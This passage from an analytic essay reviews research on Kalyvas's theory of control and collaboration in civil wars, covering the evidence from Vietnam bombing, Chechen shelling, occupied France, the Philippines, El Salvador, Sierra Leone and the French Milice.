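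Even so, the aircraft may have bombed hamlets where the Vietcong were already gaining strength in ways the ratings didn't capture. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, which predicts the bombing but affects later control only through the bombing. They used Vietcong control in July and August to predict bombing in September, and held control in September constant. Dell and Querubin, two economists who later studied the same bombing, objected that earlier insurgent strength probably affects later control in other ways.

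The results support this objection. In one version, any bombing is estimated to raise Vietcong control by 9.2 points, but a hamlet can move at most four points on the five-point scale. The comparisons of similar hamlets are more believable but cannot establish whether bombing was the cause.

### Two nearly identical hamlets

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a better way to separate cause from effect. The revised rating system used answers to 169 questions about each hamlet. A computer calculated scores from 1 to 5 on up to 19 topics, rounded each to a whole number, and combined the rounded scores into one grade from A to E. Military planners saw only the final grade, which was one factor in their choice of where to bomb.

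A hamlet that scored 4.4999 on a topic got a 4, and one that scored 4.5001 got a 5. This rounding could change the final grade and make the first hamlet look less secure. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores from old computer tapes and from probability tables found in uncatalogued military papers. They then compared hamlets just below a cutoff between two grades with hamlets just above it.

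Over the next three months, the share of months with air or artillery strikes nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above it. The average was 28 percent. The two groups had been much alike before the computer graded them. The grades made no difference in a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated them but planners did not receive them. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grades directly affected where ground troops went. Chance therefore largely decided which of two similar hamlets was bombed more.

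From these differences, they estimated what happened to a hamlet between its grading and the American withdrawal if it had the average amount of bombing, with strikes in about a quarter of all months, instead of none:

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Vietcong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
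| Vietcong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Vietcong extort money or goods from residents | 27% | +23 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

Participation in non-communist civic groups also fell, by 13 points. Guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so fighters who moved in from elsewhere could not explain the increase in these squads. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that insurgent activity fell in neighbouring villages, as it would have if bombing one village had frightened the next.

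The bombing fed on itself. Security got worse, the hamlet's next grade fell, and planners became more likely to bomb it again.

In public opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a line also reported more Vietcong terrorism and thought the police less effective against the Vietcong. This makes it less likely that American advisers reported more Vietcong activity merely to justify air strikes.

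The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The effect on guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates also extrapolate from a difference of only a few points in bombing to a much larger one. Taken literally, the figures for the Vietcong's political organisation imply that it would barely have existed without the bombing, which is hard to believe. The increase in attacks is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

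The design does not show whether people turned to the Vietcong for safety or out of anger. RAND's interviews with 2,400 Vietcong prisoners and defectors suggest that anger mattered to some. Volunteers mentioned grievances against the government more often than men the Vietcong had drafted by force did. A desire for safety would hardly explain why one North Vietnamese soldier asked to go south and fight after an American bomb killed his fiancée in Haiphong.

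Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. The Army relied on heavy firepower on its side, while the Marines placed small units in villages and put more effort into development. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Vietcong attacks, and their residents thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This result could support either side of the debate about belief and survival, because the Marines offered both services and protection.

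### Russian artillery in Chechnya

The second Chechen war began in August 1999, when two Islamist commanders, Shamil Basayev and Khattab, led fighters from Chechnya into neighbouring Dagestan, another Russian republic. Russian and local forces drove them back, and the Russian army entered Chechnya in October. After months of fighting in the towns, the insurgents gave up open battle in the spring of 2000. They split into 70 to 80 bands of 10 to 25 fighters, who ambushed patrols and laid mines.

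Russia kept nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, an area the size of New Jersey. They shelled villages and swept through others to arrest suspects, many of whom disappeared. Between 15,000 and 25,000 civilians had died by the late 2000s. If brutality creates insurgents, violence on this scale should have done so.

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite. He studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on inhabited places, all fired from bases at Shali and Khankala between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and hit 73 of the 147 villages and towns within range.

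Gunners at Shali fired 71 percent of the strikes. They followed a doctrine called harassment and interdiction, firing at random times and for varying periods, without any sign of the enemy, to make it dangerous for insurgents to move about. Lyall attributed most of the shelling from Khankala to accidents and drunken soldiers, some of whom prosecutors later charged.

The timing of such fire may be random even if the choice of village is not. Lyall therefore matched shelled villages with unshelled ones that were similar in:

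- population, poverty and dominant religious brotherhood;
- altitude and distance from other settlements;
- whether a Russian garrison was present and which rebel commander led the district;
- earlier Russian operations and insurgent attacks.

For each pair, he counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before a strike and the 90 days after it, and compared the changes. If attacks fell from four to two in the shelled village and from four to three in its match, shelling would account for a fall of one attack, because attacks also fell by one in the village that wasn't shelled.

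Shelling reduced the average number of attacks by 24 percent relative to the unshelled villages. Strikes that killed more people or destroyed more buildings did not lead to more attacks. Lyall could match villages only on what he recorded, so he may have missed some difference between them. But the shelling was haphazard, which makes this less likely than if the Russians had aimed at rebel strongholds.

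Lyall suggested two reasons for the decline. Heavy shelling can empty the countryside and cut insurgents off from food, money and recruits. Villagers can also blame the insurgents for drawing lighter shelling, and ask them to stop fighting or keep them out of the village. The second reason seems more relevant here, because the average strike killed fewer than two people and the villages remained inhabited.

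### Why the results differ

Kalyvas's theory can explain the difference, because the Vietcong could protect people and the Chechen insurgents could not. The Vietcong had a disciplined party, bomb shelters and help from North Vietnam. The Chechen insurgents were divided, and their numbers fell from an estimated 10,000–12,000 at the start of the war to 500–750 by 2005. Kocher and colleagues similarly suggested that villagers could put pressure on local Chechen bands more easily than on the Vietcong, who took orders from a party hierarchy and could draw on outside support.

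This is plausible, but none of the three studies measured protection. Lyall pointed out that insurgents' weakness may be a result of successful repression rather than a condition for it. Vietnam also provides some evidence against Kalyvas's explanation. About four-fifths of Dell and Querubin's observations came from hamlets near the lines between A and B or between B and C, where the government was fairly strong. If bombing backfires only where insurgents can protect people, it should have done the government little harm in these hamlets, but it hurt the government near both lines. Perhaps the Vietcong could still offer something there, or perhaps anger matters more than Kalyvas's theory allows.

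The studies also measured different things. The Chechnya study counted insurgent attacks, which Kocher and colleagues considered a poor measure of insurgent strength, since a quiet village may be under either side's control. Full insurgent control probably does not explain the decline in Chechnya, because so many Russian soldiers were there. But fewer attacks do not mean that villagers started to help the Russians, since they may have hated the Russians and still begged the insurgents to fight somewhere else. If a man left a shelled village to join a band in the mountains, his village's count of attacks would not rise, whereas a new guerrilla squad in a Vietnamese village would show up in Dell and Querubin's data.

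The choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference, because Dell and Querubin counted attacks too, and their best estimate is that bombing increased them.

Attitudes can also change differently from behaviour. In Afghanistan, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) asked villagers whether they supported various policies and told some of them, chosen at random, that one of the warring sides backed the policy, which let people reveal their sympathies without openly taking sides. Those harmed by the American-backed side supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not produce an equal shift away from the Taliban. Because the harm itself was not random, the victims may have differed from other people beforehand. The result nevertheless suggests that who commits the violence matters as well as how much there is, whereas a theory based only on survival would predict that equally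 deadly violence has the same effect whichever side commits it.

Lyall followed villages for 90 days and Kocher and colleagues for about three months, so the length of the studies probably explains little of the difference between their results. Dell and Querubin found that security had already worsened in the first three months after a grading, so bombing in Vietnam did not first frighten people and only later anger them. Lyall's result may still be temporary. He argued that 90 days was long enough because Chechen custom demands quick revenge, but a family that has just lost its house may need more time to find weapons and an armed group to join.

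Evidence from other wars is mixed. Dell and Querubin report that a 2010 study by Luke Condra, Jacob Shapiro and colleagues found that insurgent violence in Afghanistan increased for between six weeks and six months after counterinsurgents killed civilians, but found no such increase in Iraq. In a later study of Iraq, however, Condra and Shapiro found that attacks increased after American-led forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did. They suggested that civilians punish the side that harms them by deciding whom to inform on, which requires no new recruits and little time.

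The amount of violence may also matter. A Vietcong cadre said that his organisation was strongest in villages that had escaped shelling and weaker in those that were shelled often, because its propagandists needed quiet to work. David Elliott, a historian of the war in the Mekong Delta, concluded that a little shelling helped the Vietcong but a great deal hurt them. Dell and Querubin's comparison cannot test this, because it concerns small differences in bombing between places where planners could have decided either way. It is good evidence that slightly more bombing in Vietnam helped the insurgents, but weak evidence about what happens when an army destroys everything it can reach.

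## Occupied France: does control produce collaboration or follow it?

Dell and Querubin could treat small differences in bombing as accidents of rounding. Territorial control is rarely accidental in this way. An armed group may hold a village because the villagers wanted it there. Control, the supposed cause of civilian support, may therefore result from it, a problem social scientists call endogeneity.

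Suppose 60 out of 100 villages favour the insurgents and help them take control, while the other 40 keep them out. A researcher who arrives a year later will find people helping the insurgents in every village the insurgents control and in none of the others. Kalyvas's theory predicts the same pattern, but in this example control has not changed anyone's behaviour.

The two accounts differ about what happens when control changes for a reason unrelated to the villagers, for instance because a general needs the garrison elsewhere. If control produces collaboration, people should stop helping the army soon after it leaves, even where they liked it. If collaboration produces control, they should keep supporting the army, and may keep the insurgents out. Something else, such as a mountain range or a railway, may also affect both who rules a place and how people there behave.

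Kalyvas's model takes the initial distribution of control as given, but he accepted that popular support can affect it. In the book that contains *A Theory of Irregular War I*, he described a sequence in which insurgents take a place through force, popularity or both, and collaboration with them grows. The army then drives them out by purely military means, and collaboration with the army grows, even if people preferred the insurgents. The army's return is the useful step for testing the theory because the villagers' preferences did not cause it.

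### Villages that changed hands

In Peru's Ene Valley, collaboration seems to have followed control. Peasants there joined the Shining Path in 1988, then joined militias against it once the army returned in 1991. Since these were the same people, differences between communities cannot explain the change. But their opinions may have changed before the army returned. The Shining Path's punishments grew crueller, and by 1990 many Peruvian peasants no longer believed that the army was about to collapse. If people in the valley had already turned against the insurgents, the army would have found it easier to retake, and collaboration would have helped to produce control.

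The refugee camps of South Vietnam are better evidence that control produces collaboration. Many people in the camps sympathised with the Vietcong, but most cooperated with the government. The government had forced them to move, so they had not come under its control by supporting it. However, the Vietcong's most determined supporters may have escaped before the evacuation. The people in the camps would then have been more obedient than their old villages even if no individual had changed their behaviour.

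This kind of sorting happened in Punta Dumalag, a Philippine village that Communist cadres had organised in the late 1970s. Anticommunist vigilantes took it over in early 1988. When the journalist Gregg Jones visited a few months later, the most committed villagers had fled, but most of the population had stayed and now professed loyalty to the vigilantes. Flight can therefore explain only part of the change.

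In the Peloponnese, Kalyvas compared wartime control with the results of elections held before and after the war. The right was generally stronger in the mountains and the left in the towns and plains, but during the war left-wing guerrillas controlled the mountains and their opponents controlled the towns. This is the opposite of what we would expect if control had simply followed support.

Kalyvas called his evidence "anecdotal". It is enough to refute the idea that control always comes from popular support, but it cannot show how often or how closely behaviour follows control, because he chose the examples to illustrate his argument. One of his footnotes describes a partial counterexample. In northern Mozambique, a chief named Mahia was so alienated by the government that he welcomed the RENAMO insurgents before they could protect him. RENAMO had its own reasons for coming, including the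 area's thick forest, water and a mountain full of caves.

To measure a ruler's effect, researchers need many places where something close to chance decided who ruled. Occupied France seemed to have such places.

### The line across France

After France's defeat in June 1940, a line of demarcation divided most of the country in two. The Germans ruled the north and west directly, and the French government at Vichy ran the south. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) argued that the line's exact course was arbitrary at the level of communes, or municipalities, so two neighbouring communes could be alike in every important way except that the Germans ruled one and Vichy ruled the other. They compared resistance on the two sides, much as Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of a grading cutoff.

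"Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule" finds that resistance was significantly lower where the Germans had handed authority to Vichy. It attributes the difference to co-optation, arguing that French groups with a share in governing had less reason to resist, while violence was greater in regions dominated by groups that Vichy excluded.

Both zones had a government in place, so the comparison is between kinds of ruler, not levels of control. The finding still matters for Kalyvas's theory because it suggests that people cared about more than survival. If they had cared only about survival, they would have had little reason to obey a French ruler more readily than an equally strong German one.

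Kocher and Monteiro's *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) objected that the line was not arbitrary. The Germans needed double-track railways to move troops around France. According to Monteiro and Kocher's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, the Germans drew the line partly to keep these railways on their side. Saboteurs wanted to destroy the same railways, so the German side could have had more sabotage simply because it had more of these railways.

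Kocher and Monteiro checked this in 1,548 communes in four departments along the line. Within 20 kilometres of it, the average commune on the German side was 3.6 kilometres from the nearest double-track railway, compared with 11.7 on the Vichy side. They then compared communes that had such a railway only with each other, and did the same for communes without one. Using Ferwerda and Miller's own counts, they found these average numbers of acts of sabotage per commune:

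| Distance from the line | Railway, German side | Railway, Vichy side | No railway, German side | No railway, Vichy side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 3.41 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Up to 10 km | 2.81 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Up to 20 km | 2.57 | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All communes | 1.81 | 2.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Railways had a very large effect on sabotage. Whether an area was in the German or Vichy zone had little effect, and none of the differences between the two sides is statistically significant.

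The figures for communes within 10 kilometres show how railways could have produced the original result. They imply that 53 of the 159 communes on the German side had a double-track railway, but only 18 of the 149 on the Vichy side did. The German side averaged 1.02 acts of sabotage per commune and the Vichy side 0.40, which looks like a large effect of German rule if one ignores the railways. But if a third of the Vichy communes had also had such a railway, as on the German side, the Vichy average would have been about 0.93.

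Because railway sabotage is naturally more common where there are railways, Kocher and Monteiro also looked at armed attacks on German personnel and their collaborators. Communes with double-track railways had almost three times as many of these attacks as communes without. When they compared similar communes, none of the eight differences between the zones was statistically significant, and in six of them the Vichy side had more attacks. They also applied the statistical method that Ferwerda and Miller had used, accounting for railways. Of 50 estimates of the zone's effect, 45 were insignificant even by a lenient standard.

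### What is left of the French result

Ferwerda and Miller had answered the railway argument in a working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines* (2015), which *Lines of Demarcation* cites. The dispute does not seem to come from careless data, since the two teams classified 97 percent of the communes identically and never put the same commune on opposite sides of the line.

The best defence of the original finding is that Kocher and Monteiro's tests are too weak to rule it out. Among railway communes within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about two fewer acts of sabotage on the German side to about two and a half more. Even if German rule had nearly doubled sabotage along the railways, the test might have missed it. Within 5 kilometres, adjusting for railways removes only about half of the gap between the zones, though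 that comparison includes just 31 railway communes.

But this weakness affects Ferwerda and Miller's design too. They had to drop every commune that the line crossed, because they could not tell which side of the line an attack had happened on. This removed 106 of the 119 communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, where the two sides should have been most alike.

The timing of the sabotage is another problem. Comparing the two teams' averages suggests that only about a third of it happened before the Allied landings in June 1944. German troops had been in Vichy's zone since November 1942, so by the time of the landings the two kinds of rule differed less than they had in 1940.

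The border comparison does not show that French rule reduced resistance, though it may have. Ferwerda and Miller's point about excluded groups depends less on where the line ran. In related preliminary work with a database of violent events across France, Monteiro and Kocher have since found that both German repression and French resistance varied with the local strength of political extremists on the left and the right. This pattern is hard to explain by survival motives alone and suggests that political belief helped determine where people fought.

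Sabotage is also a poor guide to what most people did. Monteiro and Kocher stress that the Resistance was organised and worked with the Allies, so it might blow up a railway bridge because of Allied plans, regardless of what nearby villagers thought of their rulers.

Kocher and Monteiro concluded more broadly that a natural experiment is only as trustworthy as the historical research behind it. The same caution applies to Kalyvas, who used geography to argue that control comes first. He reasoned that political preferences do not create mountains, so if insurgents hold the mountains whatever people there think, military advantage must be the reason. This argument supports a claim about what causes control. It would also show that control causes collaboration only if mountains affected behaviour in no other way, but Kalyvas himself wrote that rural people often have stronger norms of solidarity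 and a tradition of defying the state. A mountain village might hide guerrillas for those reasons even if the army were just as close.

### Which villages rebels choose

Villagers' ability to act together may also affect who controls them, whatever their politics. *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* (Rubin 2018) examines this in the Philippines, where the New People's Army (NPA), the armed wing of the Communist Party, has fought the government for decades.

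He argued that a well-organised village can supply rebels efficiently with food, money and information, but can also bargain with them, offering help in return for protection and services and threatening to resist if they behave badly. Organisation should attract rebels where the state neglects people, because villagers there have no good alternative and ask for little. It should deter them where the state provides decent services, because an organised village can then demand more than the rebels can provide.

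Rubin measured control with the Philippine armed forces' yearly intelligence ratings for 2011–14. He measured how easily a village could organise by using family names from a 2008–10 census to work out which clans had intermarried. Villages where marriages linked the clans scored higher than villages of separate clans. His main analysis covered 12,472 villages, all in municipalities with an estimated poverty rate above 50 percent.

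An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 15.1 percent higher odds of rebel influence, with a plausible range of 6 to 24.9 percent. That would raise the share of villages with rebel influence in a typical year only slightly, from about 2.3 percent to about 2.6 percent. As Rubin had expected, the relationship faded as local government performance improved.

The direction of causation is also uncertain here. The census took place about forty years into the insurgency, so earlier rebel rule may have shaped the villages. If the rebels' opponents had fled, those who remained could have been more closely connected, and shared suffering could also have brought people together. Rubin pointed out that Kalyvas's theory implies the opposite, because denunciations set neighbours against each other, in which case Rubin's estimate would be too low.

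Even if close-knit villages attract rebels, the villagers may not have any say. Rebels may prefer such places because they can threaten a few respected leaders and get everyone else to obey. Rubin's team interviewed local leaders in 75 villages, partly to distinguish bargaining from coercion, and he concluded that bargaining explained the evidence better. But people who still live near an armed group may not speak freely about it, so the interviews are weaker evidence than they would be in peacetime.

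This evidence is consistent with the claim that people help whoever rules them. But it suggests that a simple comparison of rebel-held villages with others will exaggerate the effect of rebel rule, because the villages rebels hold may have been better at helping an armed group from the start.

### Measuring control without counting collaboration

Researchers can't test how control and collaboration are related if they use one to measure the other. If an officer rates a village as rebel-held because its people pay taxes to the rebels, the two will be correlated by definition. The later version of the HES partly had this problem, since it gave weight to the Vietcong's secret organisation, and intelligence ratings like those Rubin used may have it too.

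Simple measures of territorial control miss important variation. One widely used dataset records whether each rebel group controls territory and how effectively, but not how this control differs between places or changes over time. Distance from the capital, another common proxy, differs between places but does not change over time. Michael Findley and his co-authors instead estimated control from transport networks and modelled routes, as reported in the Strauss Center's *Findley on Estimating Control of Territory in Conflict Regions* (2016). Their measure is closer to military reach and does not depend on villagers' behaviour.

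*Territorial control in civil wars* (Anders, 2019) infers control from how rebels fight. Rebels who cannot operate openly in a place tend to use terrorism, such as bombing civilians, while those with more control tend to ambush and raid government forces. For example, after the Nigerian government retook strongholds from the Islamist group Boko Haram in 2015, the group increasingly used suicide bombings.

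Her method has three steps:

- She divides a country into small hexagons and adds up the terrorist and conventional attacks near each one every month, with closer and more recent attacks counting for more.
- Each hexagon gets one of four labels for the month: almost no violence, a similar amount of both kinds, mostly terrorism, or mostly conventional attacks.
- A statistical model then finds the most likely sequence of control over time, on a five-point scale like Kalyvas's. It combines the labels with assumptions about how often control changes and how reliably each label indicates it.

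The sequence matters because a quiet month may mean that either the government or the rebels are in full control. If the quiet follows months of ambushes, rebel control is the better guess, and if it follows months of bombings, government control is.

Anders applied this to Colombia from 2006 to 2017 and to Nigeria from 2008 to 2017, and considered the results promising when she checked them against other information. The estimates depend on her assumptions, which she took from theory and earlier research instead of fitting them to known cases of control. She said that when rebels avoid terrorism, they do so partly because it alienates civilians whose support they need, so civilian behaviour may still affect the measure indirectly.

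Her estimates could help researchers test whether people collaborate more with whoever controls their area, provided they measure collaboration separately. The estimates are much less suitable for testing Kalyvas's predictions about violence. The method assumes that fully controlled places have little violence, so using it to show that armed groups kill few people there would be circular.

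## El Salvador and Sierra Leone: fear, reward or conviction

Researchers can learn little about why people help an armed group from measures of control and violence. They have to ask the people themselves, or read what they told the police and the courts. Some of the best evidence of this kind concerns peasants who helped rebels in El Salvador, former fighters in Sierra Leone, and Frenchmen who joined a pro-German militia in the Second World War.

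### Helping the rebels in El Salvador

El Salvador's civil war (1980–92) killed at least 75,000 of the country's five million people. The FMLN, an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla groups, fought a government supported by the United States. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, Wood (2003) asked why many poor peasants risked their lives to help the FMLN. She worked mainly in Usulután, a coastal region where both sides kept troops for most of the war. According to her publisher, Cambridge University Press, she collected oral histories over many years, during the war and just after it, from peasants who had supported the rebels and others who had not. She also interviewed commanders on both sides.

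Wood had members of farming cooperatives draw maps of their land as it was before and after the war. Members of the La Normandía cooperative spent two days on theirs in 1992. The first map shows a 1,500-hectare cotton estate with an airstrip and a National Guard barracks. On the second, the barracks is gone and about 175 members are growing maize, sesame and chile on their own plots. Wood remarked that the mapmakers took "pleasure and pride" in the work, according to a review in the magazine America.

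La Normandía is also a small test of whether a government can win loyalty with benefits. In 1980 the government took the estate from its owners and gave it to a cooperative of former employees, hoping to weaken the insurgency, but some members continued to help the FMLN secretly.

Supporters brought the guerrillas food and information, marched, and occupied land. Soldiers and death squads killed people for doing much less, and left bodies overnight at a junction on the coastal highway. A United Nations commission later attributed more than 85 percent of the serious acts of violence it analysed to state agents or people under their direction. The killing was worst from about 1979 to 1983, but leaders of land occupations remained in danger throughout the war. About a third of the peasants who stayed in the areas Wood studied actively supported the rebels, far more than the 5 percent that Lichbach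 considered typical.

### Ruling out the usual reasons

The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that rebels prevent free riding by giving benefits only to people who help them. Wood found that his argument did not fit her cases. The FMLN had little to give early in the war, and from about 1984 anyone who stayed could farm abandoned land without helping anybody.

Protection did not explain support any better, because the FMLN could rarely protect people from the army. Some peasants fled alongside guerrilla units in the worst years, but many of them later went home or to the cities and gave no further help. Class did not distinguish the supporters either, since those who stayed out and those who informed for the government were also poor. Wood could not credit strong village ties, because landlords and the search for distant work had broken up the old peasant communities long before the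 1970s.

Wood concluded that moral and emotional motives were essential. One member of a land defence committee did not know whether incomes would rise after the war, but was sure of having won one thing, "that we not be seen as slaves". In *Ethnographic Research in the Shadow of Civil War*, a later chapter on her fieldwork, she called part of this motive the "pleasure of agency", meaning pride in successfully asserting one's interests and identity. Free riders could farm the same abandoned land as neighbours who had taken part, but they could not share this pride.

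The claim that supporters gained nothing material is weakest for the end of the war. In May 1991 tenants took over the Hacienda California, an estate they had been renting. Peace was close, and both sides were trying to settle their supporters on the rich coastal land. The tenants eventually got title to part of the estate. Wood pointed out that people who occupied land could already farm abandoned land, but a legal title is worth much more than temporary use when the owners may be about to return. The prospect of title does little to explain why people carried supplies in 1982, when nobody could have known how the war would end.

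Many of Wood's interviews took place after the cooperatives had won their land, when people may have remembered more pride and less fear than they had felt at the time. The interviews from the war years are less open to this criticism. Wood could not interview the dead, and the estimate of one third leaves out those who had fled.

It is also hard to tell how much helping increased the supporters' risk. As in the Argolid, staying out was not safe, because in the worst years the army killed people on suspicion alone. The two thirds who did not help had lived under the same landlords and soldiers, so outrage can explain who helped only if the supporters felt it more strongly or had better opportunities to act on it.

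Residents' convictions may have been the same all along, but what they dared to do depended on who could punish them. They began planting on the Hacienda California in secret in 1983, paid rent once the government had a firmer hold on the nearby town, and seized the estate only in 1991. When the National Guard came with a new leaseholder, the residents blocked the entrance while journalists documented the confrontation.

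### Fighters on both sides in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone's civil war (1991–2002), the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) fought the government and local militias known as the Civil Defence Forces. In the summer of 2003, Humphreys and Weinstein (2004) worked with PRIDE, a Freetown organisation, to survey a representative sample of 1,043 former fighters. They also questioned about 200 civilians. An international court had not yet begun its trials, so former fighters probably had less reason to worry about what they admitted.

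Because the survey includes civilians, it is more informative than interviews with fighters alone. Knowing that most rebels were poor does not explain why they joined if most of their neighbours who never fought were equally poor.

In *Who Fights?* (2008), Humphreys and Weinstein used the comparison to test three rival theories of why people take part: grievance, personal rewards such as money or safety, and pressure from friends and community. They found some support for all three and concluded that the theories are not really rivals.

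People who were poor, had little access to education or felt politically alienated were more likely to fight, as grievance theories predict, but this was true on both sides. Anger at the government does not easily explain why people would join a militia that defended it. Humphreys and Weinstein suggested that these traits may instead indicate a general readiness to take part in violence, or that elites find such people easier to manipulate. Poor people may also have had fewer ways to leave before an armed group reached them.

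The RUF abducted most of its fighters. It also promised recruits jobs, money and women, according to the 2004 report, while the militias met their members' basic needs and made their families safer. For abducted fighters, the question of motive is mostly why they stayed. Fear of punishment is an obvious reason, but a teenager the rebels had forced to fight against his own district might also have had nowhere to go.

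These answers have their own bias. A former rebel who wants his neighbours to take him back has good reason to say he was abducted, and a former militiaman to say he was defending his village. Some respondents were also recalling decisions made more than ten years earlier. The comparison of backgrounds is more reliable than the stated motives, since few people would lie about their schooling to excuse what they did in the war.

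The survey covers fighters, so it cannot show why farmers paid taxes to the RUF or kept quiet about it. Fighting demands much more of people than these forms of collaboration, and abduction is much harder to use on those who stay at home and only have to keep silent.

### Joining the Milice to stay out of Germany

Court records can also reveal motives. The historian Paul Jankowski used them to study the Milice, a French militia that hunted the Resistance during the German occupation. A note in the book that contains *A Theory of Irregular War I* gives his estimates of why men joined:

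| Reason for joining | Share of recruits |
|---|---|
| To escape forced labour in Germany | Between a quarter and a third |
| Jobs and privileges | About 10% |
| Conviction | About 5% |
| Pressure from family and friends | About 5% |
| Several reasons | The rest, or about half |

These shares are rough. Another note in the same book cites the same pages of Jankowski's work but puts the share of recruits with mixed motives as high as 80 percent. Some of these men may have partly believed in the cause, so the 5 percent figure does not mean that the other 95 percent had no political beliefs.

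The labour draft began in earnest in early 1943, and joining a collaborationist party normally brought an exemption. One Marseille man who joined explained that he had a widowed mother, a wife and a six-month-old baby to feed. A policeman in the same city joined the Milice after he heard the BBC announce that a third of his colleagues would be deported, a report meant to drive people into the Resistance.

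Most of the maquis, the Resistance bands in the hills, were men avoiding the draft. According to Kalyvas, young men who wanted to escape it were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. This fits his theory well, since the same fear led men to opposite sides depending on which group was within reach.

Jankowski (1991), in *In Defense of Fiction*, thought this was only partly true. Most men who dodged the draft joined nobody and hid on farms or with friends. Around Toulouse, about a fifth of the men called up fled, and about a quarter of those who fled joined the maquis, or about 5 percent of all the men called up. In the Jura, in eastern France, the corresponding figure was about 10 percent. Many of those who joined accepted harsh discipline and learned to fight.

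In Marseille, by contrast, men who had joined the collaborationist Parti Populaire Français to avoid the draft stayed away from its meetings, and one had his name removed from its lists. Jankowski concluded that men joined both sides out of fear, but that resisters, unlike most collaborators, had some sense of a wider cause.

The sources probably exaggerate that contrast. A man on trial for collaboration in 1945 was better off pleading fear than admitting he had believed in a German victory, so conviction may have motivated more than 5 percent of the Milice. Former resisters had an incentive to overstate their conviction. Jankowski advised caution with the statements of accused collaborators, though he found that witnesses often corroborated them.

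Men also described themselves differently depending on who had caught them. In May 1943 French gendarmes arrested a group of young draft dodgers who had joined the Resistance and were hiding in a farmhouse. The gendarmes' notes describe them as weak, frightened and easily led, much as a court psychologist in 1945 described a drifter who had joined the other side. People's behaviour when nobody was questioning them is better evidence, and it shows a difference that is hard to dismiss between men who avoided party meetings and men who stayed in the maquis through hunger and cold.

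### Early joiners and later followers

These findings may be reconciled if the few who start early act from conviction and the many who follow want security. France fits this explanation fairly well. The first resisters, in 1940 and 1941, often came from existing circles of socialists, army officers, Catholics or university teachers. Of 298 people arrested in Marseille in those years for agitation against Vichy or the Germans, only 16 were unemployed, so few of them were drifters. Large numbers of people took to the hills when the labour draft began.

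Other movements changed similarly. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, and later relied more on a draft. By one estimate cited in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, at least 80 percent of the Soviet partisans who joined after the spring of 1942 did so unwillingly or because they had no alternative.

El Salvador does not fit so easily, because the later supporters there could have stayed out. The formal model at the end of Wood's book explains them better. Wood describes some peasants for whom helping was worthwhile whatever anyone else did, and others for whom it was worthwhile only if enough people took part, which made it safer and more satisfying.

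An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose taking part places a burden of 10 on a villager who acts alone, and the burden falls by 1 for every ten people who join. Of 100 villagers, ten value taking part at 11, another ten at 9.5 and the remaining eighty at 7. The first ten join regardless, which lowers the burden to 9, so the next ten join too. The burden is now 8, still too high for the rest, and the movement stops at twenty people. If the eighty had valued taking part at 8.5, the whole village would have joined.

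The followers in this example want the same thing as the founders, only less strongly, and they act only when it is safe. The French draft dodger, by contrast, joined to escape danger. Both kinds of people join late, but when the danger passes, those who joined for safety should lose interest, while those whom danger had held back should do more. In the areas Wood studied, land occupations and other collective action spread again as state terror declined, so danger seems to have held back many of the later supporters there.

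The reconciliation also doesn't account for the abducted fighters of Sierra Leone, who acted neither from conviction nor because they had chosen the safer side. Early recruits are not always believers either. Peter Hart found that brothers made up between 37 and 58 percent of the members in the IRA battalions he examined for 1916–23. Veterans could rarely recall exactly when or how they had joined, and a man with the right relatives or friends usually became a Volunteer along with them.

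Conviction can also come after joining. In the Guatemalan town of Cotzal, the army forced reluctant men into a civil patrol, which in time became a source of solidarity among them. An interviewer who met these men ten years later might have mistaken their loyalty for the reason they joined.

### Ideology with few believers

Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood (2014), in *Ideology in civil war*, argued that ideology matters even if only a few people act from conviction, because armed groups in similar situations behave very differently. Without ideology, they wrote, it is hard to explain why some groups carry out mass killings and others hold back.

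Even if leaders use ideology as a tool to recruit and discipline people, some people must sincerely believe in it, because an appeal to beliefs that nobody holds would not move anyone. A committed minority may be enough, since it can write the rules, train recruits and punish those who disobey, and the others will follow the rules whatever they think of them. In the maquis, for example, draft dodgers took orders from political and military leaders who had joined for other reasons.

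Discipline may explain some effects that seem to come from ideology. In Sierra Leone, better-disciplined units abused civilians less among both the rebels and the militias, even though the two had different aims. Discipline could come from ideology, but also from a capable commander or regular supplies.

A ruling group's ideology matters to civilians even if they do not share it, because it helps determine what the group demands of them. A villager may obey two successive rulers for the same reason, to stay alive, but one may want his rice and silence while the other wants him to attend weekly meetings and his daughter to join the youth league.

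## Colombian villages that refused every armed group

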